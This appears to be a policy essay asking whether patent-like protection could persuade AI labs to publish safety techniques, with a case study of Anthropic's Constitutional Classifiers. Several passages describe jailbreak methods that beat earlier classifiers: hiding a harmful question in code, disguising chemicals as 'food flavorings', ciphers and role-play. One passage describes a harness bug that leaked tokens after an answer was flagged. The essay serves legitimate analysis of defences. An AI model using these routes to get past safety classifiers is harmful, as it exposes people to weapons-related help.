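# Could patent-like protection get AI labs to publish their safety techniques?

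## Patents, trade secrets and the proposed bargain

A patent is a temporary right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. Governments grant it on the condition that the inventor publishes how the invention works. The main alternative is a trade secret, which is information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, keep much of what they know secret, including some of their methods for making those systems safe. A rival that knew of such a method could make its own systems safer too. A disclosure bargain modelled on the patent might persuade labs to publish these methods in return for legal protection or some other reward. The US Supreme Court described patents as this kind of bargain in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), calling disclosure "the quid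 pro quo of the right to exclude".

### What a patent requires and what it gives

In the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, inventors apply for patents at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). Its examiners check, among other things, that the invention is new and would not have been obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. Most of the application is the specification, which describes the invention and how to make and use it. The claims, numbered sentences at the end, define what others may not do without permission. For a program that screens requests to a chatbot, the specification might explain over thirty pages how to build it, while the main claim is one long sentence covering any system in which a second model scores each request before the chatbot answers. A rival whose system fits that sentence infringes, even if the system is very different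 from the one in the specification.

The U.S. Code's *§ 112. Specification* requires a patent's description to be full, clear and exact enough "to enable any person skilled in the art" to make and use the invention. Lawyers call this enablement. The description must also set out the best way the inventor has in mind of carrying out the invention. Some trial and error is acceptable. The usual test, according to the law firm Klarquist's *Patent Defenses*, is whether a skilled reader could make and use the invention without undue experimentation.

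The broader a patent claim, the more the specification has to teach. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the drug company Amgen had described 26 antibodies by their exact chemical sequence. It claimed every antibody that attaches to a particular region of one protein and stops that protein from interfering with the body's removal of cholesterol, a class that might have contained millions. Amgen argued that scientists could find the rest by following its instructions, but the Court held that these were little more than research assignments and struck the claims down. By the same logic, a lab that found one way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests could not claim every way of doing so unless its specification taught the whole class.

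The USPTO publishes most applications 18 months after filing. According to the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, an applicant can opt out by certifying that it will not file abroad, and the application then stays confidential unless a patent issues. If a lab describes its method in a paper or talk before filing, it has one year from that disclosure to apply in the United States before the disclosure counts against it.

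A patent generally lasts 20 years from the filing date, provided the owner pays the maintenance fees. During that time the owner can exclude others from using the invention, including people who came up with it independently. A patent does not give its owner the right to use the invention, which may also fall under somebody else's patent. The USPTO does not enforce patents, so the owner has to find infringers and sue them. A US patent applies only in the United States and its territories, but anyone in the world can read it.

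### What a trade secret protects

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, gives three tests for a trade secret in its *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation*. People in the relevant business must not generally know the information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. No office registers or examines the secret. Protection has no fixed end, but it is much narrower than a patent's. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) treats theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means of acquiring a secret, but expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering (working backwards from a product to the method behind it). Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes trade secrets as easier to obtain than patents but more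 fragile.

*Kewanee* shows both how fragile trade secrets are and how the law protects them. Harshaw Chemical began research in 1949 on synthetic crystals that help detect radiation. It spent more than $1 million, and by 1966 it could grow a crystal 17 inches across, which nobody else had done. Harshaw did not patent its processes. Several employees then left for a new competitor, Bicron, which grew a 17-inch crystal within about eight months of its founding. Because the employees had signed confidentiality agreements, a court could order them not to use or disclose 20 of Harshaw's 40 claimed secrets. Harshaw would have had no case against a stranger who had worked out the same processes alone.

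Once the USPTO publishes a patent specification, nothing in it is secret, so a firm has to choose between a patent and trade secrecy for any single piece of knowledge. It can still patent one part of a technology and keep the rest secret. In *A Practical Guide to Protecting AI Models with Trade Secrets*, Ghiam and Pauling (2025) advise companies to decide separately which parts of a model to protect, such as the data, the algorithm and the fine-tuning process (the further training that adapts a model to its purpose). A lab could therefore patent the outline of a training method and keep secret the data that make it work. Labs can also publish without seeking any protection, and often do.

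### Safety techniques and evidence about risk

A safety technique is a method for making an AI system behave as intended, for checking that it does, or for protecting it from misuse and theft. Three examples show how differently such methods fit the patent system:

- **A refusal recipe.** Developers train a model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals and of harmless requests paired with helpful answers, so that it learns to tell them apart. Much of the value may lie in details such as the mix of examples, the order of the training stages and the settings that keep the model from refusing too much.
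- **A screening classifier.** A separate model reads what users type and what the main model writes, scores both for danger, and blocks text that scores too high.
- **Weight protection.** The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A lab might encrypt them, or limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them.

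Labs also hold evidence about risk, including the results of tests for dangerous abilities, records of failures, and reports of incidents in which a system caused harm or nearly did. A patent can cover a new testing method, since a method is a process, but a finding that a particular model helped testers plan an attack is not an invention. Trade secret law can protect both. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists experimental research data among the things it can cover, and WIPO's guide includes failed experiments, because a competitor who knows of them can avoid repeating them. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that even the fact that a developer has achieved some capability could qualify. Patents could therefore get labs to publish their safety techniques and still leave the evidence about risk secret. For a regulator deciding whether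 a model is safe to release, that evidence may well matter more than the technique.

### The argument for a bargain

For any given technique, the case for using patent-like protection to bring it into the open needs five premises:

1. Labs withhold techniques that would be useful to others.
2. They withhold them for fear of losing an advantage.
3. Protection would be worth more to them than secrecy.
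4. The published text would teach other developers to use the technique.
5. The right to exclude would not prevent more safe use than the publication enables.

Evidence on whether labs withhold useful techniques comes from what they publish, what they patent, and what current and former staff report. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research*, which warns that it is speculative in places, collects statements from staff that some safety work stays internal. But an unpublished result may not be useful, and counting missing papers would overstate the loss if most of them recorded small improvements.

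The same sources also bear on why labs hold back techniques, though motive is harder to establish. The post lists commercial reasons: a lab may want customers to see it as the only safe supplier, or may want a head start if regulation tightens. But the post also acknowledges that ordinary causes probably explain most of the unpublished work, since writing a paper takes time and engineering work often seems too minor to write up. Some results could help attackers, and others would embarrass the lab, for instance by revealing a safeguard that it considers too expensive to use. Protection from competitors would address none of these concerns. It is most relevant to the lab that wants to be the only safe supplier, which is a problem for the proposal because that lab would value a patent as a way to stop everyone else from using the technique.

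Evidence on how patent protection compares with secrecy comes from patent law, economic models, surveys of firms, and natural experiments (changes in law that affected some inventors and not others). In *Kewanee*, Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, compared a patent to a barrier and trade secrecy to a sieve, and thought the chance that an inventor would rely on secrecy for an invention believed to be patentable was "remote indeed". Justice Marshall, who agreed only with the result, answered that secrecy can be the better choice for an inventor who plans to use or sell the invention rather than license it, because secrecy has no time limit. IPWatchdog's *Back When the Supreme Court Got It Right On IP* (2024) likewise approves of the outcome but calls the majority's main reasoning flawed. AI labs look much more like Marshall's inventor than Burger's, because they build safety techniques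 into their own products and do not need to sell licences to profit from them.

Company lawyers who spoke to Managing IP for *How businesses choose between trade secrets and patents* said they consider whether they could get a patent, whether they could detect infringement, and whether the invention could realistically stay secret. Infringement would be hard to detect for a recipe that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because a rival would use it on its own computers and outsiders would see only the resulting refusals, which many other recipes also produce. How a lab protects its model weights is even harder to observe. However, the law firm Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* describes better reverse engineering of AI systems as a growing threat to secrecy. That makes patents more attractive, since a secret is worth less if it will soon leak.

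Researchers can test whether readers learn from patents by asking scientists and engineers, and by examining the patents themselves. Enablement sets only a minimum, so an applicant can satisfy it and still practise obfuscation, which means writing the patent so that readers learn as little as possible. The specification may also leave out know-how, the practical knowledge that makes a method work well and that engineers often never write down. Even an amount of experimentation that a court finds reasonable could be expensive if every attempt requires training a large model.

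Evidence on the final premise comes from studies of blocking, where patents or the fear of them stop others from applying or improving an invention, and from the histories of earlier patented safety inventions. A patent's effects have to be compared with those of secrecy, under which other labs may find the technique for themselves. Suppose one of ten labs invents a screening classifier, and four of the other nine would eventually develop the same thing. If the inventor keeps its classifier secret, those four still get the safeguard. If it patents the classifier and licenses six labs, two more labs have the safeguard than under secrecy. If it licenses only two, and the rest obey the law and find no substitute, two fewer do. The majority in *Kewanee* thought that most inventions have several independent discoverers within a fairly short time, and concluded that secrecy does society little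 harm. If that is true of AI safety, it also weakens the case for patents, because a patent restricts even labs that later discover the technique independently.

These premises can conflict. A patent that its owner cannot enforce blocks nobody, but it also gives a lab little reason to give up secrecy. A patent that discloses very little appeals to a lab precisely because others cannot learn the technique from it. Evidence for one premise may therefore count against another, and it would be a mistake to combine the favourable findings without checking that they concern the same kind of technique.

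### Three versions of the proposal

The simplest version uses existing patent law, so no legislature has to act. A lab applies for a patent on its classifier or on its method for getting a model to refuse harmful requests. All five premises then apply in full, as do the limits that courts have placed on software patents.

A more ambitious approach is for a legislature to change the terms of patents on safety techniques. It could shorten them, require owners to license anyone who wants to use the technique, or demand working code along with the specification. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is a precedent for field-specific rules, since it bars patents on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. Owners can also limit their rights voluntarily. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use its patents only defensively, with exceptions for parties that bring or threaten claims against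 it or that harm it or its users. Calvin and Leung suggest in *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (2020) that patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together, could encourage responsible conduct among developers. Each of these changes reduces the danger of blocking, but most also make the patent less valuable to the lab. A legislature could instead make secrecy less attractive by weakening trade secret law. In *Kewanee*, Marshall distinguished offering inventors an exchange from pressing them into it, and concluded that Congress had meant only to make the offer.

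The remaining version rewards labs for publishing with something other than exclusivity, such as money or relief from a legal burden. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests tax breaks for research that demonstrably improves results on independent safety tests. Hattingh describes a federal liability bill under which a developer that wants a safe harbor (protection from certain lawsuits) must make a public disclosure and may withhold trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety. Hattingh also gives a constitutional reason for preferring an exchange to a command. US law treats trade secrets as property, so a statute that forced labs to publish them could be a taking that requires compensation. Voluntary disclosure in return for a benefit can avoid this problem.

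A reward that carries no right to exclude removes the danger of blocking, and it can cover test results and incident reports as well as techniques. The lab must still value the reward more than its secret, and readers must still be able to learn from what it publishes. Somebody must also decide how much each disclosure is worth. The market largely does this for patents, since a patent on a useless method earns its owner nothing, but a tax authority or regulator would have to judge whether a lab had published a technique that works.

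## What AI labs publish, patent and keep secret

AI labs already publish many safety techniques without any legal protection in return. The number they withhold is harder to find out, because outsiders can't count techniques they haven't heard of. Evidence of withholding comes mostly from staff who talk to journalists and from outside evaluators whose reports the labs may redact.

### Safety papers from 2022 to 2024

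*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving the human feedback that labs use to train models. Another 19 were about interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches its answers. Ten were about robustness (how well a system behaves in unusual or hostile conditions) and nine were about tests for dangerous abilities. The remaining 11 covered five smaller topics. The review found no papers on controlling models that may be working against their developers.

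The large share of papers on human feedback is some evidence against the claim that labs hide whatever would help a competitor. Delaney and colleagues point out that training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more useful, so the labs were publishing most in an area with obvious commercial value.

The count leaves out unpublished work and anything the labs shared in a form other than a paper. Delaney and colleagues also treated research on making models harder to steal as a separate subject, so the count does not measure how open labs are about weight protection. They thought interpretability research was fairly unproblematic to publish and some robustness research was safer to keep private. The labs did publish more interpretability research, but without knowing how much of each kind they produced, we cannot tell whether caution explains the difference.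 The count also ends before the two papers on Anthropic's classifiers and the first reports of tighter publication rules at Google DeepMind.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field such as chemical weapons, so a person without expertise could use it to get help with every step of a dangerous process. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explained how Anthropic trains separate models to catch such attempts.

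The developers first write a constitution, which here means a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. It might allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model that Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes questions and answers in each category. The developers translate and paraphrase this material, rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They train one classifier on the results to check what users type. Another checks the main model's answer as it is produced and can cut it off partway through if it is harmful.

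Anthropic then offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made a prototype answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it impractical to deploy. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

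Anthropic also published the results of a test in which its defences failed. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000 and listed the most effective kinds of attack, including ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words.

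A year after the original paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described the system's successor and two ways of beating the older design. An attacker could scatter a harmful question through computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that a classifier reading only the answer would not flag it.

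The researchers responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. Attackers found two serious weaknesses in it over 226,000 queries, compared with 13 over 695,000 for the older design. It also cost about 50% more to run, so the team put a linear probe in front of it to reduce the cost. A probe takes numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

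The probe watches every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, it passed on about 5.5%. For those conversations the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how to train the probe. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to score each token for harm without access to later ones. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores because some of them lead to harmful answers. The researchers therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position in proportion to exp(average score). Positions with high average scores then dominate the training, and harmless openings have almost no effect.

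In 1,736 hours of attacks on the finished system, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation used by one of its larger models.

The paper is detailed enough for readers to check Anthropic's summary of it. Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the original design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that baseline is only about a third.

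They left out a good deal as well:

| Part of the 2026 system | What Cunningham and colleagues published | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Both stages and the weights for combining their scores | The name of the internal model behind a smaller classifier used in tests |
| Training | How the probe learns, which settings worked and which alternatives did worse | The training data and the constitution |
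| Thresholds | The share of traffic that the probe escalates and that the system refuses | The probe score that triggers escalation in production |
| Testing | Queries and serious weaknesses found for four versions | The eight forbidden questions and the attack that succeeded |

Sharma and colleagues had already published a constitution for chemical weapons, however, so a competent team could build a system of this type from the two papers if it generated its own data and tuned its own thresholds. At least one team seems to have done so. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a family of "constitutional classifiers", including one version trained on about 1.2 million examples, with weights that anyone can download. The team set a separate threshold for each type of harmful content, using data it had kept out of training. This suggests that other developers can do without the data and thresholds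 missing from the two papers, though it doesn't establish that HaloGuard resists attack as well as Anthropic's system does.

The 2026 paper even contains some know-how. It reports that recomputing the model's internal numbers during training was much faster than storing and reloading them. It also warns that bugs in the surrounding software can defeat a classifier that works perfectly. In an earlier test by Sharma and colleagues, one such bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

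Anthropic got no protection for any of this in exchange for publishing, but it had other reasons to publish that did not depend on stopping others from using the technique. Delaney and colleagues argue that a reputation for safety helps a company attract staff and customers, and Anthropic's 2025 announcement ends with a recruitment notice. Public attacks also gave the company test data that it would have struggled to produce alone. Its legal form also leaves some room for generosity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI.

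### Patents on the same techniques

A lab can publish a technique and still apply for a patent on it. The USPTO keeps most applications confidential for 18 months, so in early December 2026 its public files contain few applications first filed after early June 2025. Anthropic could have waited until January 2026 to file in the United States on the method in its original classifier paper, and such an application would normally stay confidential until mid-2027. Anthropic has until January 2027 to apply for a patent on anything it first disclosed in the January 2026 paper. It is therefore too early to conclude that Anthropic has given up patent rights to these methods.

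Patent counts don't help much either. Commercial databases disagree about how many patents Anthropic holds, and their totals appear to include filings made before the company existed. Even a correct total would combine safety techniques with a lab's other inventions. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively, so its holdings are limited evidence of whether it wants to exclude rivals.

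Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI had already described a similar arrangement in 2025, in the technical reports it publishes with new models. In that system, a filter that needs little compute checks whether a conversation touches on a dangerous topic, and a classifier that needs more compute examines the ones that do. By the time Anthropic's paper appeared, a patent claim covering every two-stage screening system would probably have failed for lack of novelty. If someone had obtained such a patent earlier, both labs might have needed a licence for safeguards that they now run without one.

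The narrower idea of weighting errors by the exponential of the averaged score looks more like something Anthropic could claim as its own, although the authors say it is closely related to a method that McKenzie and colleagues published in 2025. Even if a court found such a training method eligible for a patent, Anthropic would struggle to enforce the patent, because no one could tell from a finished chatbot's refusals how a rival had weighted the errors.

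### What labs are known to withhold

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The report was based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Those papers introduced the design behind modern chatbots, and rivals built their businesses on it.

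Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) gives competition as the motive. All of these articles draw on the same newspaper report, so they amount to one piece of evidence, and the embargo they describe applies to strategic research in general rather than to safety techniques. More relevant to safety, Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Depending on what the weaknesses were, this work could be evidence about risk that customers and regulators would want.

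In the best-documented recent case, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic kept the right to redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its broadest conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help competing labs move faster.

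A UK House of Commons committee asked for the redacted material. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, calling the information highly commercially sensitive and repeating that it could speed up other developers' work. White acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

Verification matters here because Anthropic and METR did not fully agree. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and showed METR a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Readers with only the public documents would struggle to judge who is right.

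Labs have been more forthcoming on other subjects. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from cases marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic took part in both studies and redacted far more of the important evidence from the one about the speed of research. This may be because it guards information about making AI more capable more closely than information about AI misbehaving, but two studies with different scopes and levels of access are not enough to be sure.

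AI companies also go to court to keep secrets. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers describe trade secret suits as a powerful tool that companies increasingly use against competitors and former employees. They attribute the trend to fierce competition for engineers and a shortage of other intellectual property protection for AI. The shortage is mildly encouraging for a disclosure bargain, since stronger patents might relieve some of the pressure to rely on secrecy. The competition for engineers is less encouraging, because an engineer who changes jobs takes along a great deal of know-how that no patent would have described. Harshaw had this problem when its crystal growers left for Bicron. The threat of a suit can also make staff more cautious about discussing their work, including safety work, with people at other labs.

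### Four reasons for secrecy

Labs leave research unpublished to protect a commercial advantage, to avoid helping attackers, to avoid speeding up AI capabilities, or to save the effort of writing it up. These motives often overlap, and a lab has little reason to say which one mattered most.

DeepMind reportedly imposed its embargo for commercial advantage. A safety technique can also be commercially valuable if it makes a product more pleasant to use or cheaper to run. Anthropic's newer classifiers did both by reducing refusals and computing costs, and the company still published them. A lab may also suppress an unflattering test result for commercial reasons, but to protect its reputation rather than an invention.

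The classifier papers omit at least some details to avoid helping attackers. Sharma and colleagues say in a footnote that they left out certain details to keep the system secure. The 2026 paper leaves out the thresholds and the successful attack, both of which would help someone trying to get past the classifiers, while a rival could manage without them.

Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's assessment belongs partly to the third group. White's letter mentions that the company's chief executive had called in September for AI companies to "pace the frontier". A company that thinks progress is dangerously fast would not want to give everyone else faster methods, and it would also not want to lose its lead. White gives both reasons in the same sentence, and an outsider cannot tell from the letter how much each one mattered. Safety research can raise the same worry about speeding up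 progress, because some of it makes models more capable as well as safer.

The effort of writing up research gets less attention than the other three reasons for not publishing, but it may account for more unpublished work. *On closed-door AI safety research* takes this view, and Delaney and colleagues also mention that companies may not want to go to the trouble of writing a paper. Internal review adds to the effort, and a researcher at DeepMind who has to persuade several colleagues before publishing may decide that a modest improvement is not worth it.

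### Does secrecy protect a safeguard?

A bargain that encourages labs to publish their safeguards makes sense only if the safeguards still work after publication. Security engineers have long been suspicious of defences that rely on secrecy, an approach they call security through obscurity. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key stays secret. A defence that works only while attackers are ignorant of it can fail without warning. Secrecy also excludes friendly experts who might have found the flaw earlier.

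Anthropic's experience partly supports this view. The company told participants in its paid test how the system was built, and they still failed to find a universal jailbreak. The test had no comparison group without this information, so it cannot show how much the information helped. But it does show that a classifier can withstand thousands of hours of attacks by people who know its design. Further testing by experts then exposed the weaknesses that the 2026 system was designed to fix.

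Classifiers are only partly comparable to ciphers. A good cipher has no known shortcut for breaking it, and its owner can quickly replace a stolen key. A classifier always makes some mistakes, and an attacker needs to find only a few of them. Cunningham and colleagues say that no defence is perfectly robust, and acknowledge that experts outside the paid programme used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of their system. Information can help attackers find such weaknesses faster. Anthropic noted that its public demonstration was easier to break than a real product because an automatic grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough.

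Secrecy is most useful for the parts of a safeguard that would let attackers practise in private. An attacker who has a classifier's weights can test millions of prompts against it without the developer noticing. If the attacker has to use the live product instead, the developer can watch, and Anthropic says it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the system in response. This is a good argument for withholding the weights, the exact thresholds and any attack that still works, but a much weaker one for withholding the general design, which other developers need most.

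### Why a patent answers only the commercial reason

A patent lets a lab sue other developers who use its technique. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon has no reason to fear such a suit, because they won't build a competing classifier, but they can read the specification once the USPTO publishes it. An exclusive right therefore does not make up for revealing a detail that the lab keeps secret because attackers could use it.

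A patent also wouldn't necessarily reveal the details that Anthropic left out of its papers. If other developers can generate their own training data and set their own thresholds, as HaloGuard's developers did, a lab could probably meet the enablement requirement with an explanation much like the one it has already published without patent protection.

If a lab fears speeding up AI, keeping a technique secret slows its spread much better than patenting it. A patent owner could refuse to license the method to rivals, but to enforce that refusal it would have to discover what they were doing inside their own research departments. A US patent would also leave developers in other countries free to read the method and use it there.

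Patents offer some reward for the effort of writing up a technique, but they also add to that effort. Lawyers have to draft the application and argue with an examiner, and the owner then has to pay fees to keep the patent in force. A lab might accept this for a major invention, but it is unlikely to for a small adjustment to a training recipe. If most unpublished safety work consists of such adjustments, patents will leave most of it unpublished.

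The proposal therefore depends on techniques that a lab hides mainly because rivals would copy them, and that it could describe without giving attackers much help. The lab would also need a way to notice when rivals used them. Such techniques may well exist, but the documented cases are poor examples. Anthropic published its classifiers without being offered protection in return, leaving out only details that would mostly help attackers. Its redactions from METR's report covered evidence about the pace of its research, and DeepMind's embargo covered strategic papers on generative AI in general.

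## What patent law offers a lab that files on a safety technique

A safety technique can be new, useful and well explained and still not qualify for a US patent. The law covers new and useful processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, but the Supreme Court excludes laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. Software often fails this test, called eligibility, because a program can look like mathematics or an old idea moved onto a computer.

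### Eligibility in the United States

The test for whether software can be patented comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). Alice owned patents on using a computer as a go-between in financial trades, so that neither side risked paying and getting nothing back. Under the test, a judge first decides whether the claims amount to an abstract idea. If they do, the judge looks for an "inventive concept" that makes the patent significantly more than a patent on the idea itself. The Court held Alice's patents invalid because settling trades through an intermediary was an old practice and using an ordinary computer added nothing inventive to it.

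The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all US patent appeals, applied this test to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025). Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television stations show which games. Its patents called for "any suitable machine learning technique", and it conceded that it had not improved machine learning itself. The judges held that applying an established machine-learning method to a new kind of data does not qualify for a patent. They wrote that repeated training on selected material is "incident to the very nature of machine learning" and so does not count as an improvement (opinion reprinted in the appendix to Recentive Analytics' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2025). They also invoked the disclosure bargain, reasoning that allowing a claim to a concept with no account of how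 to carry it out risks defeating the purpose of the patent system.

A basic refusal recipe would struggle to qualify for a patent under this reasoning, because its novelty lies mostly in which examples the developers choose, and everyone who trains a model chooses examples. The Federal Circuit confirmed the approach in July 2026, when it rejected claims on analysing orthodontic images. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* treats that ruling as an extension of *Recentive*, but Morgan Lewis' *All Bark, No Bite* (2026) points out that the judges announced no general rule against patents on deep learning.

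The USPTO has been more welcoming, in a case that began at one of the big labs. In 2016 DeepMind researchers published a way to train a model on a new task without destroying what it had learned on an old one, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Their method estimates how much each of the model's internal numbers mattered for the old task and makes the important ones costly to change:

error to minimise = error on new task + (λ/2) × Σ importance × (new value − old value)²

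The sum runs over all the model's internal numbers, and λ sets how strongly training protects the old task. DeepMind applied for a patent on training of this kind, and the USPTO's appeal board rejected the claims as abstract. In September 2025 a review panel overturned that rejection in *Ex parte Desjardins*. The panel agreed that the claims contained mathematics, but found that the specification described an improvement in how the model itself works.

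The USPTO's deputy commissioner for patents then told examiners how to apply the decision (Kim, 2025, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*). Under these instructions, the specification must give enough detail for a skilled reader to recognise the improvement, not just assert it, and the claim must include the steps that produce it.

Some refusal training would fit this pattern. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a method that preserved them while the model learned something new would closely resemble the one in *Desjardins*. The error weighting that Cunningham and colleagues used for Anthropic's probe also changes how a model learns, and a lab could probably describe it as a technical improvement.

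Older precedents support the eligibility of screening classifiers. Kim lists virus scanning and a system that monitors network traffic for suspicious activity among the inventions that courts have found eligible. But an email filter failed because its claims contained nothing that would produce the benefits its owner described. A claim on having a second model check each request for danger might well fail for the same reason. A lab would have a better chance claiming a probe that reuses numbers the main model has already computed, which reduces the computation needed for screening. Weight protection resembles network security and should usually pass if the lab claims a specific mechanism.

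The USPTO's instructions bind its examiners but not the courts. The appeal board has already followed *Desjardins* in a business-methods case, accepting the technical advantage the applicant had stated, according to Fish & Richardson's *PTAB Reverses 101 Rejection Under Desjardins Framework*. But in February 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled for Amazon against the owner of a machine-learning patent, according to *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts* (Mealey's, 2026). A lab could therefore obtain a patent from the USPTO and lose it the first time it sued someone for infringement.

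The Supreme Court has shown little interest in clarifying patent eligibility. It declined to hear Recentive's appeal in December 2025 (IPWatchdog, *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims*, 2025). Last month it turned away two more petitions on computer-related inventions (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*, 2026). Congress could instead pass a bill that would replace the judge-made exceptions to eligibility with a defined list of exclusions and leave the rules on novelty, obviousness and disclosure alone (A&O Shearman, *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act*, 2026). The bill had its first hearing before the full Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2026.

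Recentive Analytics argued in its petition that inventors who cannot get patents will keep their advances secret, and cited a statement by IBM that uncertainty about eligibility would push the company towards trade secrets. The argument is plausible, though it comes from a losing litigant. The current rule does have one advantage if the aim is to trade protection for disclosure, because a lab has to explain how its improvement works to get a patent.

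### Eligibility in Europe

The European Patent Convention excludes computer programs "as such" from patent protection. The European Patent Office (EPO) takes this to mean that any claim involving hardware, however ordinary, counts as an invention. It then ignores the features that contribute nothing technical and judges whether the rest is new and inventive.

The UK followed a different test for almost twenty years, until the UK Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). The case concerned a neural network that recommends music and other media by the emotional response they produce. The court held that a neural network is a computer program, whatever machine runs it. But it must run on some machine, and under the EPO's approach that was enough to make the claims an invention. The court then sent the application back to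 the UK patent office to determine which features contribute something technical. Nobody had applied that step in the UK before, so it is still unclear how much easier the ruling has made it to patent AI there.

The EPO's requirement that an invention be technical could be a serious problem for a screening classifier. Under the office's guidelines for examiners, classifying text solely by its content serves a linguistic purpose and is not in itself technical. A classifier that decides whether a message is about nerve agents does something very similar. A lab might do better to claim the way its classifier reduces computation, although EPO examiners don't accept every such reduction as technical. Encrypting model weights is much more likely to count as technical.

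### A lab's own papers and products

An eligible technique must still be new and nonobvious. DeepMind won on eligibility in *Desjardins*, but its claims remained rejected for obviousness, according to the USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision addressing AI*. Obviousness is a particular problem in AI because researchers publish so much. An examiner can combine one paper on filtering with another on language models and reject a claim that neither describes in full.

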